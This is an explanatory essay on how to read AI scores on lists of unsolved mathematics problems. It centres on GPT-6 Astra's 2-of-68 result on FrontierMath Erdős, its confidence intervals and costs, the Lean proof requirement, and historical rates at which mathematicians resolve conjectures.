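# Comparing AI and human solve rates on open problems: what a score of a few percent shows

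## Why a score on unsolved problems has no built-in scale

An open problem is a precisely stated question with no known solution. Mathematics has thousands of them, and in 2025 and 2026 several research groups began testing AI systems on fixed lists of open problems and publishing the share each system solved, which was mostly small. To interpret such a score, a reader needs to know how many of the same problems mathematicians would have solved, given a similar chance.

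*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, resolved 2 of 68 open conjectures, a score of 3%. Whether that is a good score depends on how many of these problems mathematicians working without AI would have solved with similar effort. It is remarkable if they would have solved one in 200, but poor if they would have solved one in five. Without that comparison, 3% can't be read as a failing grade, as it would be on an exam. The fact that people had solved none of the 68 doesn't show that the model is superhuman either, because only unsolved problems could get onto the list. People were bound to start at zero however good they are at problems of this kind.

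The conjectures come from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to catalogue them on a website. The site held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, at the time of Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Some had attracted almost no attention, while others are central to whole subfields. Bloom picked the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult.

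### Where an ordinary benchmark gets its scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. On an ordinary benchmark, somebody already knows the answer to every question, so graders can check responses against an answer key, and a score of 100% is possible. Answer keys do contain mistakes, but their owners can find and fix them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a well-known set of hard math questions.

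People can also take the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people, calls for identical tasks, instructions, response format and access to tools. Some studies also match computing power and time limits, as *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, did for the human experts, at least two of whom attempted each task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns that people with too little time or too little reason to try will produce an artificially low baseline.

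Epoch AI has measured a human baseline for FrontierMath. According to its *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts worked at MIT in eight teams, each with 4.5 hours and internet access to attempt 23 questions. The average team solved 19%, while o4-mini-medium, then the leading AI system on FrontierMath, solved 22%. If a question counts as solved when any of the eight teams got it, the human figure rises to about 35%.

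It is unclear whether the average or the pooled figure should count as the human score. The pooled figure gives people up to eight tries to the model's one. The average is probably too low, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects. The competition also had a different mix of difficulty from the full benchmark. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, the average rose to around 30% and the pooled figure to 52%. Epoch AI did not trust this correction much, because it also put o4-mini-medium at about 37%, when the model's actual score on the full benchmark was 19%.

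A careful measurement thus left the human baseline anywhere between 19% and 52%, which was still precise enough to be useful. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, reached 87% on the main part of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI had revised the questions since the competition, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the model scored above the human baseline.

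The newer human baseline in *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a different weakness. Five teams, with 25 people in all, worked on 79 problems, again for about 4.5 hours. Together the teams solved 50.6% of the problems, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 60.8%. The team of researchers with doctorates scored below the best undergraduate teams. Son and colleagues attribute this to the format, because a short session on many topics rewards contest training over deep knowledge of one field. They also caution that a human time limit and a model's token budget (a cap on how much text it can process or produce) are not directly comparable. If results from a 4.5-hour session understate researchers' ability on questions with known answers, they are a poor guide to how researchers would do on questions that take months.

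### What fails when nobody has the answers

Open problems have no answer key, and some may also be impossible to solve. Epoch AI maintains a separate list called FrontierMath: Open Problems, on which most tasks require either an algorithm or a concrete object, such as a polynomial with a certain property. A program can confirm that a submitted object works, but it can't confirm that none exists, so a task whose object doesn't exist has no acceptable answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates in *About FrontierMath* that at least 10% of the tasks, and probably less than 40%, are unsolvable.

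One of those tasks amounted to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any space that can be stretched and bent into the four-dimensional sphere also matches it under the stricter rules that calculus needs. When Epoch AI chose the task, mathematicians had no consensus on whether the conjecture was true. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers disproving it and a Lean proof of one counterexample, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes. If the conjecture had been true, no system could ever have solved the task, and the failures would have been no evidence about ability.

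Nobody knows the highest possible score on a set of unsolved problems, because nobody knows how many of them are impossible. Adamczewski and Bloom count 50 problems on Epoch AI's Open Problems list. If between 10% and 40% of them are impossible, a perfect solver would solve between 30 and 45. Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for the list, because it retires each problem once somebody solves it.

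FrontierMath Erdős avoids most of this trouble by accepting either a proof of a conjecture or a proof of its negation, so a problem can be solved even if its conjecture is false. The exception is a conjecture that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute. The theoretical maximum score is therefore near 100%, but that does not show how many of the 68 problems are within reach of existing methods. The firmest available figure is a lower bound of 17, or 25%. That is how many had been solved, by any solver, as of 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

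It is also impractical to get a human score by giving the list to a group of mathematicians and waiting. For the first 14 tasks of the Open Problems list in *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI asked the contributing mathematicians to guess how long the person best suited to each problem would need, working full time, for a 50% chance of solving it. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Contributors stressed that these might be no better than noise, but even the shortest is far longer than an afternoon session at MIT. At one year per problem, a list of 68 would take 68 years of specialist labour, and nearly every problem has a different best-suited specialist. Many of the obvious candidates have also already tried. Contributors' estimates of how many mathematicians had made serious attempts ranged from 2–4 to 50–100 per task.

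### Solve rates and the human base rate

A *batch* is a list of open problems fixed before anyone is scored on it. To *resolve* or solve a conjecture is to prove or disprove it. The *solve rate* is the number of problems resolved divided by the number attempted, under a stated budget and number of attempts. *Exposure* is the amount of effort behind a count, measured in calendar time, working hours or money. The *human base rate* is the share of a batch that researchers working without AI would be expected to resolve with a stated exposure.

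In symbols, let *pᵢ(T)* be the chance that people resolve problem *i* given exposure *T*. For a batch of *n* problems the human base rate is

*B(T)* = [*p₁(T)* + *p₂(T)* + … + *pₙ(T)*] / *n*.

Suppose people have a 10% chance of solving one problem in a batch of four, a 2% chance on each of two others, and no chance on the fourth because it is impossible. The base rate is the average of these chances, 14% divided by four, or 3.5%. Most batches this small would yield no human solution, which is one reason a human count of zero is weak evidence that the human rate is zero.

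A score on unsolved problems can be compared with the human base rate, much as an ordinary test score is compared with 100%, even if nobody knows which tasks are impossible. Suppose a fifth of the tasks in a batch have no solution. A model that solves 5% of the solvable tasks will score 4% overall, and people who solve 10% of them will have a base rate of 8%. The model does half as well as people by either measure, because the impossible tasks lower both figures in the same proportion.

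Comparing AI and human solve rates works only if both sides can earn credit in the same way. A mathematician who proves that the object sought does not exist has settled the question and can publish the proof, but a grading program that accepts only the object cannot give an AI credit for the same proof.

### Checking a solution without a key

The strictest check uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. In FrontierMath Erdős, each conjecture is written in Lean, and a model must submit a Lean proof of the statement or of its negation. A separate program then confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement, with no extra assumptions. The verdict is yes or no and doesn't depend on trusting the model. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the question mathematicians are asking, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted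 about an earlier set of OpenAI results.

Because Lean is strict, a correct argument can fail to count. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. The ordinary written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, Epoch AI reports, mainly because it had to build up a deep earlier result that Lean's library lacked. A score that counts only Lean proofs therefore reflects the ability to translate mathematics into code as well as mathematical ability, and probably understates mathematical ability.

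The counterexample to the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture came with two different proofs, only one of which had a Lean version. Morrison (2026), who had helped develop the theory behind the other, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that it might therefore be "nonsense" and started a project to write the missing Lean proof.

Where the answer is an object, an ordinary program can test it. HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems, relies on programs throughout. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, describe three sorts of check:

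- For an exact formula, the program compares its value with a reference number, to as many as 20 decimal places.
- For a record, such as the densest known packing, it tests whether the submission beats the best published result.
- For an object that nobody has found, it tests every property that the object must have.

Matching 20 digits is strong evidence for a formula but does not prove it. The checking programs can also be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI withdrew two tasks from its Open Problems list in July 2026 because the tasks' checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. They also object that most open problems call for a general proof, which this kind of checker cannot test.

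Expert referees can judge any kind of argument, but reviewing takes a lot of work. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems its contributors have solved but not published, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. They could weigh novelty and exposition, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. The organisers would have to repeat this work for every new system.

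Using AI models as referees is cheaper, but the score depends heavily on which model is the referee. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had four models judge the same answers to 82 open problems in mathematics and physics. Two judges passed 9 of GPT-6 Astra's answers, a third passed 13, and the fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 15, so Astra's solve rate ranged from 11.0% to 18.3%. Sol, like Astra, is an OpenAI model, and it was the strictest of the four judges with every system from another developer. It may have been biased, or it may have been better at spotting real errors, and without an answer key there is no way to tell which from the scores alone.

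### What a fair comparison has to match

Three questions decide whether a model's solve rate and a human one belong side by side.

- Did both sides face the same problems? Mathematicians choose what to work on and drop what looks hopeless, whereas a model under test has to attempt the whole batch.
- Did both have the same exposure? The model's budget on FrontierMath Erdős was $300 and 72 hours per problem, and some of the conjectures have had decades of human attention.
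- Did "solved" mean the same thing for both? A mathematician's proof counts once other experts accept it, and a model's may have to be in Lean.

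## The 3 percent score on FrontierMath Erdős and its margin of error

FrontierMath Erdős is closer to a controlled experiment than most reports of AI solving open problems. Every model faced the same list under the same rules, without human help, and Epoch AI published the failures along with the successes. But 2 solutions out of 68 is a small count, so the score has a wide margin of error. The score also depends on the spending limit and the requirement that proofs be written in Lean.

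### How Epoch AI ran the test

Bloom's 68 conjectures make up about a tenth of the open problems on his site. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that Bloom included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He set no upper limit on difficulty. The conjectures cover 65 numbered problems, with one problem appearing as three conjectures and another as two. Contributors to Formal Conjectures, a public library maintained by Google DeepMind, had already written 50 of the statements in Lean. Epoch AI used an AI system to write the other 18, and Bloom checked that each one matched the original problem.

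Each model worked as an agent, which means it could run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. It had Lean, computer algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access. It could also hand parts of the work to helper agents. Each model got one attempt per conjecture. The attempt ended when the model produced a valid proof or disproof, spent $300 on computing, or reached 72 hours of working time.

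Epoch AI tested three models from OpenAI (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1). Only Astra solved any problems. It disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. All the other attempts used up their budgets without a solution. Epoch AI published these scores on 1 September 2026 and said it would keep testing new models.

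Problem 126 is about adding *n* different positive whole numbers in pairs and counting the primes that divide at least one of the sums. Erdős and Paul Turán showed in 1934 that the number of these primes is at least a constant times log *n*. Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster than log *n*. Astra proved that it must, by showing that it is at least a constant times √*n*. This is a large improvement, since for a million numbers the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

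Problem 74 is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph is two-colourable if its points can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi asked about infinite graphs in which deleting a few lines from any piece with *n* points makes that piece two-colourable. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of deletions grows with *n*. Astra showed that three colours are always enough if the number of deletions grows slowly enough.

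### The solution that went over budget

Astra also disproved a third conjecture, Problem 1, in the same run, but Epoch AI did not count it. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of two have this property. For example, no two selections from 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same total. Erdős conjectured that there is a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ that the largest number in such a set never falls below. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

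Adamczewski and Bloom left out the disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the software that tracked spending used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at a recorded $300 had really cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom then recalculated every cost at the true prices and kept only the solutions under $300.

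This correction is fair to the other models, since an attempt that failed with $550 would also have failed with $300. It is less clearly fair to Astra, because when Astra had really spent $300, its budget display showed about $160 spent and $140 left, so it had no reason to hurry. With an accurate display, it might have finished problem 1 for less money, or it might have done worse on its other attempts. Without the correction, the score would be 3 of 68, or 4.4%.

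### What a solution cost

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. If each attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so its expected cost is *c*/*p*. With *c* at $300 and *p* at 3%, that is $10,000. Adding up the costs of the run gives nearly the same answer. Sixty-six failures at $300 each, plus $218 and $247 for the two successes, come to $20,265, or about $10,100 per solution.

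That total is what the run would have cost under the intended limit. Because of the pricing problem, the actual run must have cost Epoch AI about $37,000 at Astra's true prices. It produced three solutions, at about $12,000 each, so the estimate changes little.

The figure of $10,000 per solution applies only to a new batch of similar problems on which Astra's success rate is also about 3%. Spending another $20,000 in the same way on this list would probably solve problems 74 and 126 again instead of new ones.

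### What more attempts and more money added

Epoch AI made many further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and sometimes with a different agent set-up. Epoch AI reports these separately because they did not follow the benchmark's rules. Across all attempts, including the scored run, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
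|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 3% is the share of the list that Astra solved with one attempt and $300 per problem. The 7%, or five of 68, is the share that it solved at least once when Epoch AI made more attempts and spent more, so it is not a better estimate of the same quantity. More attempts can raise the 7% figure but not lower it. If a model has a one in three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in three attempts is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

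With the larger budgets, a single attempt at each problem would solve about 3.2 problems, or 4.7% of the list. This is the sum of the success rates in the table for the five problems, 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3. So part of the gap between 3% and 7% comes from bigger budgets and part from having several tries. The estimate is rough because the budgets varied and the table leaves out attempts that crashed before reaching a verdict.

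The extra solutions were expensive. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The original run had already produced proofs or disproofs of three of them, so the additional $180,000 or more produced only two new solutions, to problems 548 and 571. Both are substantial results. Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, about how many lines a graph needs before it must contain every tree (a connected graph with no loops) of a given size. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five.

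A lower spending limit would have cut the score sharply. Two of the six solutions to problem 74 cost less than $100, and none of the solutions to problem 126 did. With a limit of $100, Astra would have solved about a third of a problem on average, for an expected score of 0.5%. With a limit of $200, the expected score would have been 1.7%. These scores are also approximate, since a model told it has less money may work differently.

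*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) provides better evidence on how spending affects solve rates. It tested models on a larger set of easier problems, 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, most of which had probably received little attention. Solve rates rose by around ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau at $200 per problem. Five solved problems are too few to show whether the Erdős conjectures follow a similar curve.

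The failures in the extra attempts are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Astra made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the conjectures it never solved, or about three each. A model with a 63% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Probably few of the 56 had that high a chance of being solved, but three failures can't rule it out for any one of them.

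### How precisely 2 out of 68 fixes the rate

Even with the budget and the number of attempts fixed, the score has a margin of error. Suppose Astra has an underlying success rate *p* on problems of this kind, and the 68 conjectures are independent draws from a large pool of such problems. A 95% confidence interval is a range for *p*, calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time.

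The usual method starts with the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample of problems to another. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* problems, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a score of 2/68, that is about 2 percentage points. Going two standard errors either way gives a range from −1% to 7%, but a success rate can't be negative.

The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. With so few successes, the curve is a poor fit. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals calculated this way on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend other methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

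An exact interval avoids the bell curve by working directly with the probabilities of each count. The lower limit is the rate at which 2 or more successes would be surprisingly many, with a probability of only 2.5%:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁸ − 68*p*(1 − *p*)⁶⁷ = 0.025

The solution is *p* = 0.36%. The upper limit is the rate at which 2 or fewer successes would be surprisingly few:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁸ + 68*p*(1 − *p*)⁶⁷ + 2,278*p*²(1 − *p*)⁶⁶ = 0.025

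The number 2,278 is the number of possible pairs among 68 problems. The solution is *p* = 10.2%, so the exact interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%.

Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals somewhat too wide and prefer a Wilson or Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval, an approximation that works well for small samples, is 0.8% to 10.1% here. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all success rates as equally likely gives 0.9% to 10.1%. The choice of method affects the lower end of the range but hardly changes the upper end.

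If mathematicians would have solved one in five of these problems with similar effort, Astra did worse, because 20% is far above this interval's upper limit. If they would have solved one in 200, Astra appears to have done better, but 0.5% is just inside the exact interval and just outside the other two. For any human rate between about 1% and 10%, we can't tell from the score whether Astra or the mathematicians did better.

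The cost per solution is equally uncertain. Dividing $300 by each end of the exact interval gives anything from about $3,000 to $84,000.

The four scores of zero also need an interval. Epoch AI's benchmark page shows error bars of one standard error, which is zero for a score of 0%. That would imply that these models could certainly never solve such a problem. The exact method gives an upper limit of 5.3%, the success rate at which 68 straight failures would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, found by solving (1 − *p*)⁶⁸ = 0.025.

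The rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes, which gives 4.4% here. This is slightly lower than the exact interval's 5.3% because the rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, while the exact interval allows 2.5% on each. By either method, a model that scored 0% could have a true success rate higher than Astra's 3%.

### Whether Astra beat the other models

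Astra's interval overlaps those of the other models, but all five attempted the same problems, so it is better to compare their results problem by problem. Astra solved problems 74 and 126, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved neither. Both models failed to solve the other 66 conjectures, so those don't help tell the two apart.

If the two models were equally good, Sol would have been as likely as Astra to win each of these problems. Each model would have had a 1/4 chance of winning both. The *p*-value, which is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if there is no real difference, is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. Researchers usually look for a *p*-value below 0.05, which would take six wins and no losses. At its success rate here, Astra would need about 200 problems to get six wins.

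The standard rises further when several models are compared, because more comparisons create more chances for a fluke. Five models make ten pairs, and a correction in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, would require the smallest of the ten *p*-values to be below 0.005. Astra would then need nine wins without a loss, or a score of 13%, so the headline scores alone do not establish a ranking.

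The repeated attempts make it hard to attribute the two successes to luck. Astra solved problem 74 on all six attempts and problem 126 on all four, each time for less than $300. In a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs and three among the four proofs. Ten successes don't prove that Astra would always succeed, though. The exact lower limits on its success rate are 54% for problem 74 and 40% for problem 126.

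Sol, like the other models besides Astra, had only one attempt at each problem, so its failures on these two could be due to chance. Astra's scored attempts are excluded here because they are what singled out these two problems. That leaves five successes by Astra on problem 74 and one failure by Sol. If the models were equally good at this problem, the failure was equally likely to fall on any of the six attempts, so the chance of its falling on Sol's is 1/6. For problem 126 there are three successes and one failure, so the chance is 1/4. The chance of both is 1/24, or about 4%, which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that Astra is better at these problems.

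The evidence that Astra is better is much stronger when the other four models are treated as a group. Together they made four attempts at each problem and failed every time. If all five models had the same chance on each problem, the probability that every failure would come from the other four is 1/126 for problem 74, 1/35 for problem 126, and about 1 in 4,400 for both. So Astra was almost certainly better at these two problems than the other models were on average, though the benchmark scores do not show it.

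These calculations assume that the extra attempts were comparable to the scored ones, which is only roughly true because Epoch AI changed the agent set-up in some of the extra attempts. A direct test would be to give each of the other four models five more attempts at both problems, which would cost at most $12,000. The results would still be weak evidence of how large Astra's advantage would be on a different set of problems.

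### Problems that are not independent

The exact interval treats the 68 conjectures as independent trials, but some of them are linked. Three are versions of the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks for the fewest colours needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7 (unless the standard axioms leave it undecided), and the benchmark has one conjecture for each number. Proving any one of them disproves the other two, so a model could score 3 of 68, more than Astra's total, with a single discovery.

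Seven other conjectures concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers where no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 5 and 7. A single new idea could in principle settle all seven, although Adamczewski and Bloom would find that very surprising. Problem 713 also has two closely related parts, on how many lines a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph.

Links like these make the score less precise, because a batch with many related problems contains less information than its size suggests. In the worst case, the problems in each group would always be solved or missed together. The list would then consist of one group of seven, one of three, one of two, and 56 single problems. The equivalent number of independent problems is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared group sizes:

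68² / (7² + 3² + 2² + 56) ≈ 39

With 39 independent problems and the same score, the interval would widen to roughly 0.1% to 14%. The real problems are less closely linked than this assumes, so the right interval is somewhere between this one and the original 0.4% to 10%.

The standard correction for linked questions is called a clustered standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found cases where the corrected standard error was more than three times the ordinary one. For Astra's score, the correction raises the standard error only from 2.05 to 2.07 percentage points. It uses the results to estimate how strongly the questions are linked, and because Astra failed all 12 of the linked conjectures, its results contain almost no information about the strength of those links. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on this correction are also unreliable when there are few data.

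Another objection is that the interval is too wide, because Bloom picked the problems he thought best rather than drawing them at random from a larger pool. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes variation due to the choice of questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. For someone who cares only about these 68 conjectures, only the second kind matters, and it seems to be small here. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time and never solved any other problem for less than $300, so another run under the same rules would probably score 3% again.

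The narrower interval would apply to Astra's score if someone could estimate how many of these same 68 conjectures people would have solved. The wider interval applies if the human rate comes from other problems, or if the aim is to predict how Astra would do on a new list.

### What the Lean requirement can hide

A confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that a model found a correct argument but failed to turn it into Lean. That translation can take a great deal of work when the argument relies on theorems missing from Lean's library, as the unit distance proof did. To write that proof's 1.2 million lines of Lean within the benchmark's limits, a model would have to produce nearly five lines per second for 72 hours, at a cost of one fortieth of a cent per line, with no time or money left for finding the argument. The unit distance proof is an extreme case, but a model that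 rediscovered it under these rules would almost certainly have scored zero for it.

OpenAI's large release of results in October 2026 is another sign of the gap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. A test that accepted only Lean would have given no credit for the rest. Those results may still be translatable into Lean, since nobody has shown that OpenAI tried equally hard on all of them.

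It is hard to say how many solutions Astra lost because of the Lean requirement, since Adamczewski and Bloom do not report how many of the failed attempts had reached a convincing argument in ordinary language. Among the five conjectures that Astra solved, the arguments for problems 74 and 126 use only elementary methods, and Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof of problem 548 "surprisingly short and elegant". One would expect this pattern if Lean were filtering out solutions that need a lot of background theory, but also if the model were simply better at finding short, elementary arguments.

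A general inability to write Lean does not explain the zeros. In the test on integer sequences, which used a similar set-up, Adamczewski found that Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200 each. It solved none of the Erdős conjectures with $300 each. However, conjectures about integer sequences mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations, so they are less likely to need theory that the library lacks. The comparison shows that the Erdős conjectures are much harder for the model, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the mathematics and how much from translating it into Lean.

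The rules also give no credit for some results that mathematicians would value. For example, if a model showed that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, experts might consider that a sufficient answer for now, but it would count as a failure on the benchmark.

Errors in the Lean statements could instead raise the score, because a misstated problem is often easier to settle. Epoch AI acknowledged that the 18 statements written by AI might contain errors and was looking for more experts to check them. Such errors are unlikely to have affected the two counted solutions, since Bloom has studied both arguments and describes them as answers to the questions Erdős asked.

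## How often human mathematicians solve problems like these

Because people had solved none of the 68 conjectures when Bloom made the list, an estimate of the human base rate has to come from other collections, in which people have solved some problems but not others.

Three such collections suggest that people solve between 0.6% and 1% of open problems per year. Recent updates to the Erdős problems website suggest 10%, but that figure is a poor estimate for problems this hard. At 0.6% to 1% per year, mathematicians would take three to five years to solve two of the 68 problems.

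### Hazard rates and survival curves

The *hazard rate* is the chance that somebody solves a problem still open today within the next unit of time, usually a year. If this rate is *h* every year, the share of problems still open *t* years after someone posed them is

*S*(*t*) = *e*⁻ʰᵗ

A graph of this share over time is a *survival curve*. Medical researchers use them to show how many patients are still alive at each point after a diagnosis. With a constant hazard rate, the share falls by half every (ln 2)/*h* years, where ln 2 is about 0.693. A rate of 1% a year gives a half-life of about 69 years.

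The human base rate over *T* years is 1 − *e*⁻ʰᵀ, which is close to *hT* when *hT* is small. If *h* is 1% a year, people would solve about 0.68 problems from a batch of 68 in one year, and about 0.11 in two months.

### How to count problems that are still open

Suppose mathematicians have solved three of the five conjectures on a list, after 10, 30 and 50 years, and the other two are still open after 20 and 40 years. The solved conjectures took 30 years on average, but this is too short as an estimate for the whole list because it ignores the two open ones, which may take much longer.

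Nobody knows when the open conjectures will be resolved, but they are still useful data because one has stayed open for at least 20 years and the other for at least 40. Statisticians call such incomplete records *censored*. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for drawing survival curves, counts each censored conjecture as open until its record ends and leaves it out after that.

In this example, all five conjectures are still in the count at 10 years, when mathematicians solve one, so the curve falls to 4/5, or 80%. At 20 years, the younger open conjecture leaves the count, which doesn't change the curve. At 30 years, mathematicians solve one of the three remaining conjectures, so the curve falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. The older open conjecture leaves the count at 40 years. Mathematicians solve the last conjecture at 50 years, and the curve falls to zero.

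That last drop comes from a single old conjecture, so it doesn't mean that every conjecture is resolved within 50 years. The right-hand end of a Kaplan–Meier curve is often unreliable because it depends on so few cases.

If the hazard rate is constant, a simpler estimate is the number of solutions divided by the total time the problems spent open. Here that is 3/(10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50), or 2% a year. Leaving out the open conjectures would give 3/90, or 3.3%.

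Both methods assume the list is a fair sample of the problems people posed. If someone compiled it years later from the conjectures people still remembered, it may over-represent the solved ones.

### Famous conjectures on Wikipedia

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used this method on real conjectures (Bergal, 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and recorded when mathematicians had proposed and resolved them. It updated the list in 2020, drew a Kaplan–Meier curve and fitted a constant hazard rate. The best fit had a half-life of 117 years.

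Dividing ln 2 by 117 gives a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year. At that rate, people would solve about 0.4 of the 68 Erdős conjectures in a year and 0.07 in two months.

The fit left out the last point on the curve, at 750 years, where the curve reached zero and the spreadsheet's fitting function stopped working. The omission probably matters little, because with a half-life of 117 years only about 1% of conjectures would still be open after 750 years.

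The choice of conjectures matters more. Bergal lists several possible biases:

- People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. Forgotten, unsolved conjectures would then be missing, and the estimated rate would be too high.
- People may also be more likely to remember very recent solutions. This too would probably make the rate too high, though Bergal notes that it matters only because the pace at which people pose conjectures has changed.
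- Conjectures that were especially hard to solve may be more famous. This would make the rate too low for ordinary conjectures.
- There are few data points for the latter hundred years, so that part of the curve could easily be wrong.

The third bias matters less here, since Bloom also chose his 68 problems for difficulty and interest. The first two suggest that 0.6% is too high for his list. But there are far more mathematicians today than a century ago, so people may now solve conjectures faster than the historical average. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

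The seven Millennium Prize Problems provide a rough check. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced them in 2000, before anyone knew which would be solved, so the count can't leave out forgotten failures. By 2025 people had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003. That is one solution in about 153 problem-years (3 for the Poincaré conjecture and 25 for each of the other six), or 0.65% a year.

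The close match with the Wikipedia estimate is partly luck. With only one solution, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 3.6% a year. The Millennium problems are also probably harder than most of Bloom's 68, so their solve rate should be too low for his list. The count has to stop in 2025 because AI now contributes to the solutions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, with internal Claude models in November 2026.

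### The record of the Erdős problems

Bloom's website allows an estimate from problems by the same mathematician. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, tracks the site's database through a series of snapshots. The first, from September 2025, contained 992 problems, of which 352 (35.5%) had a recorded solution.

To convert this share into a hazard rate, we need the average age of the problems. If the average age is *a* years and the hazard rate *h* is constant, then 1 − *e*⁻ʰᵃ is roughly 0.355, so *ha* is about 0.44. Erdős died in September 1996, so his problems were at least 29 years old. Problem 1, from 1931, was 94 years old. Any average between these ages gives a hazard rate between 0.5% and 1.5% a year. If we assume an average of 45 years, which would date the typical problem to around 1980, the rate is about 1% a year.

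This estimate could be too low for the whole collection, because "open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding solutions in the existing literature. If people had already solved all of these by September 2025, the true number of solved problems would have been about 452, and the rate about 1.4%.

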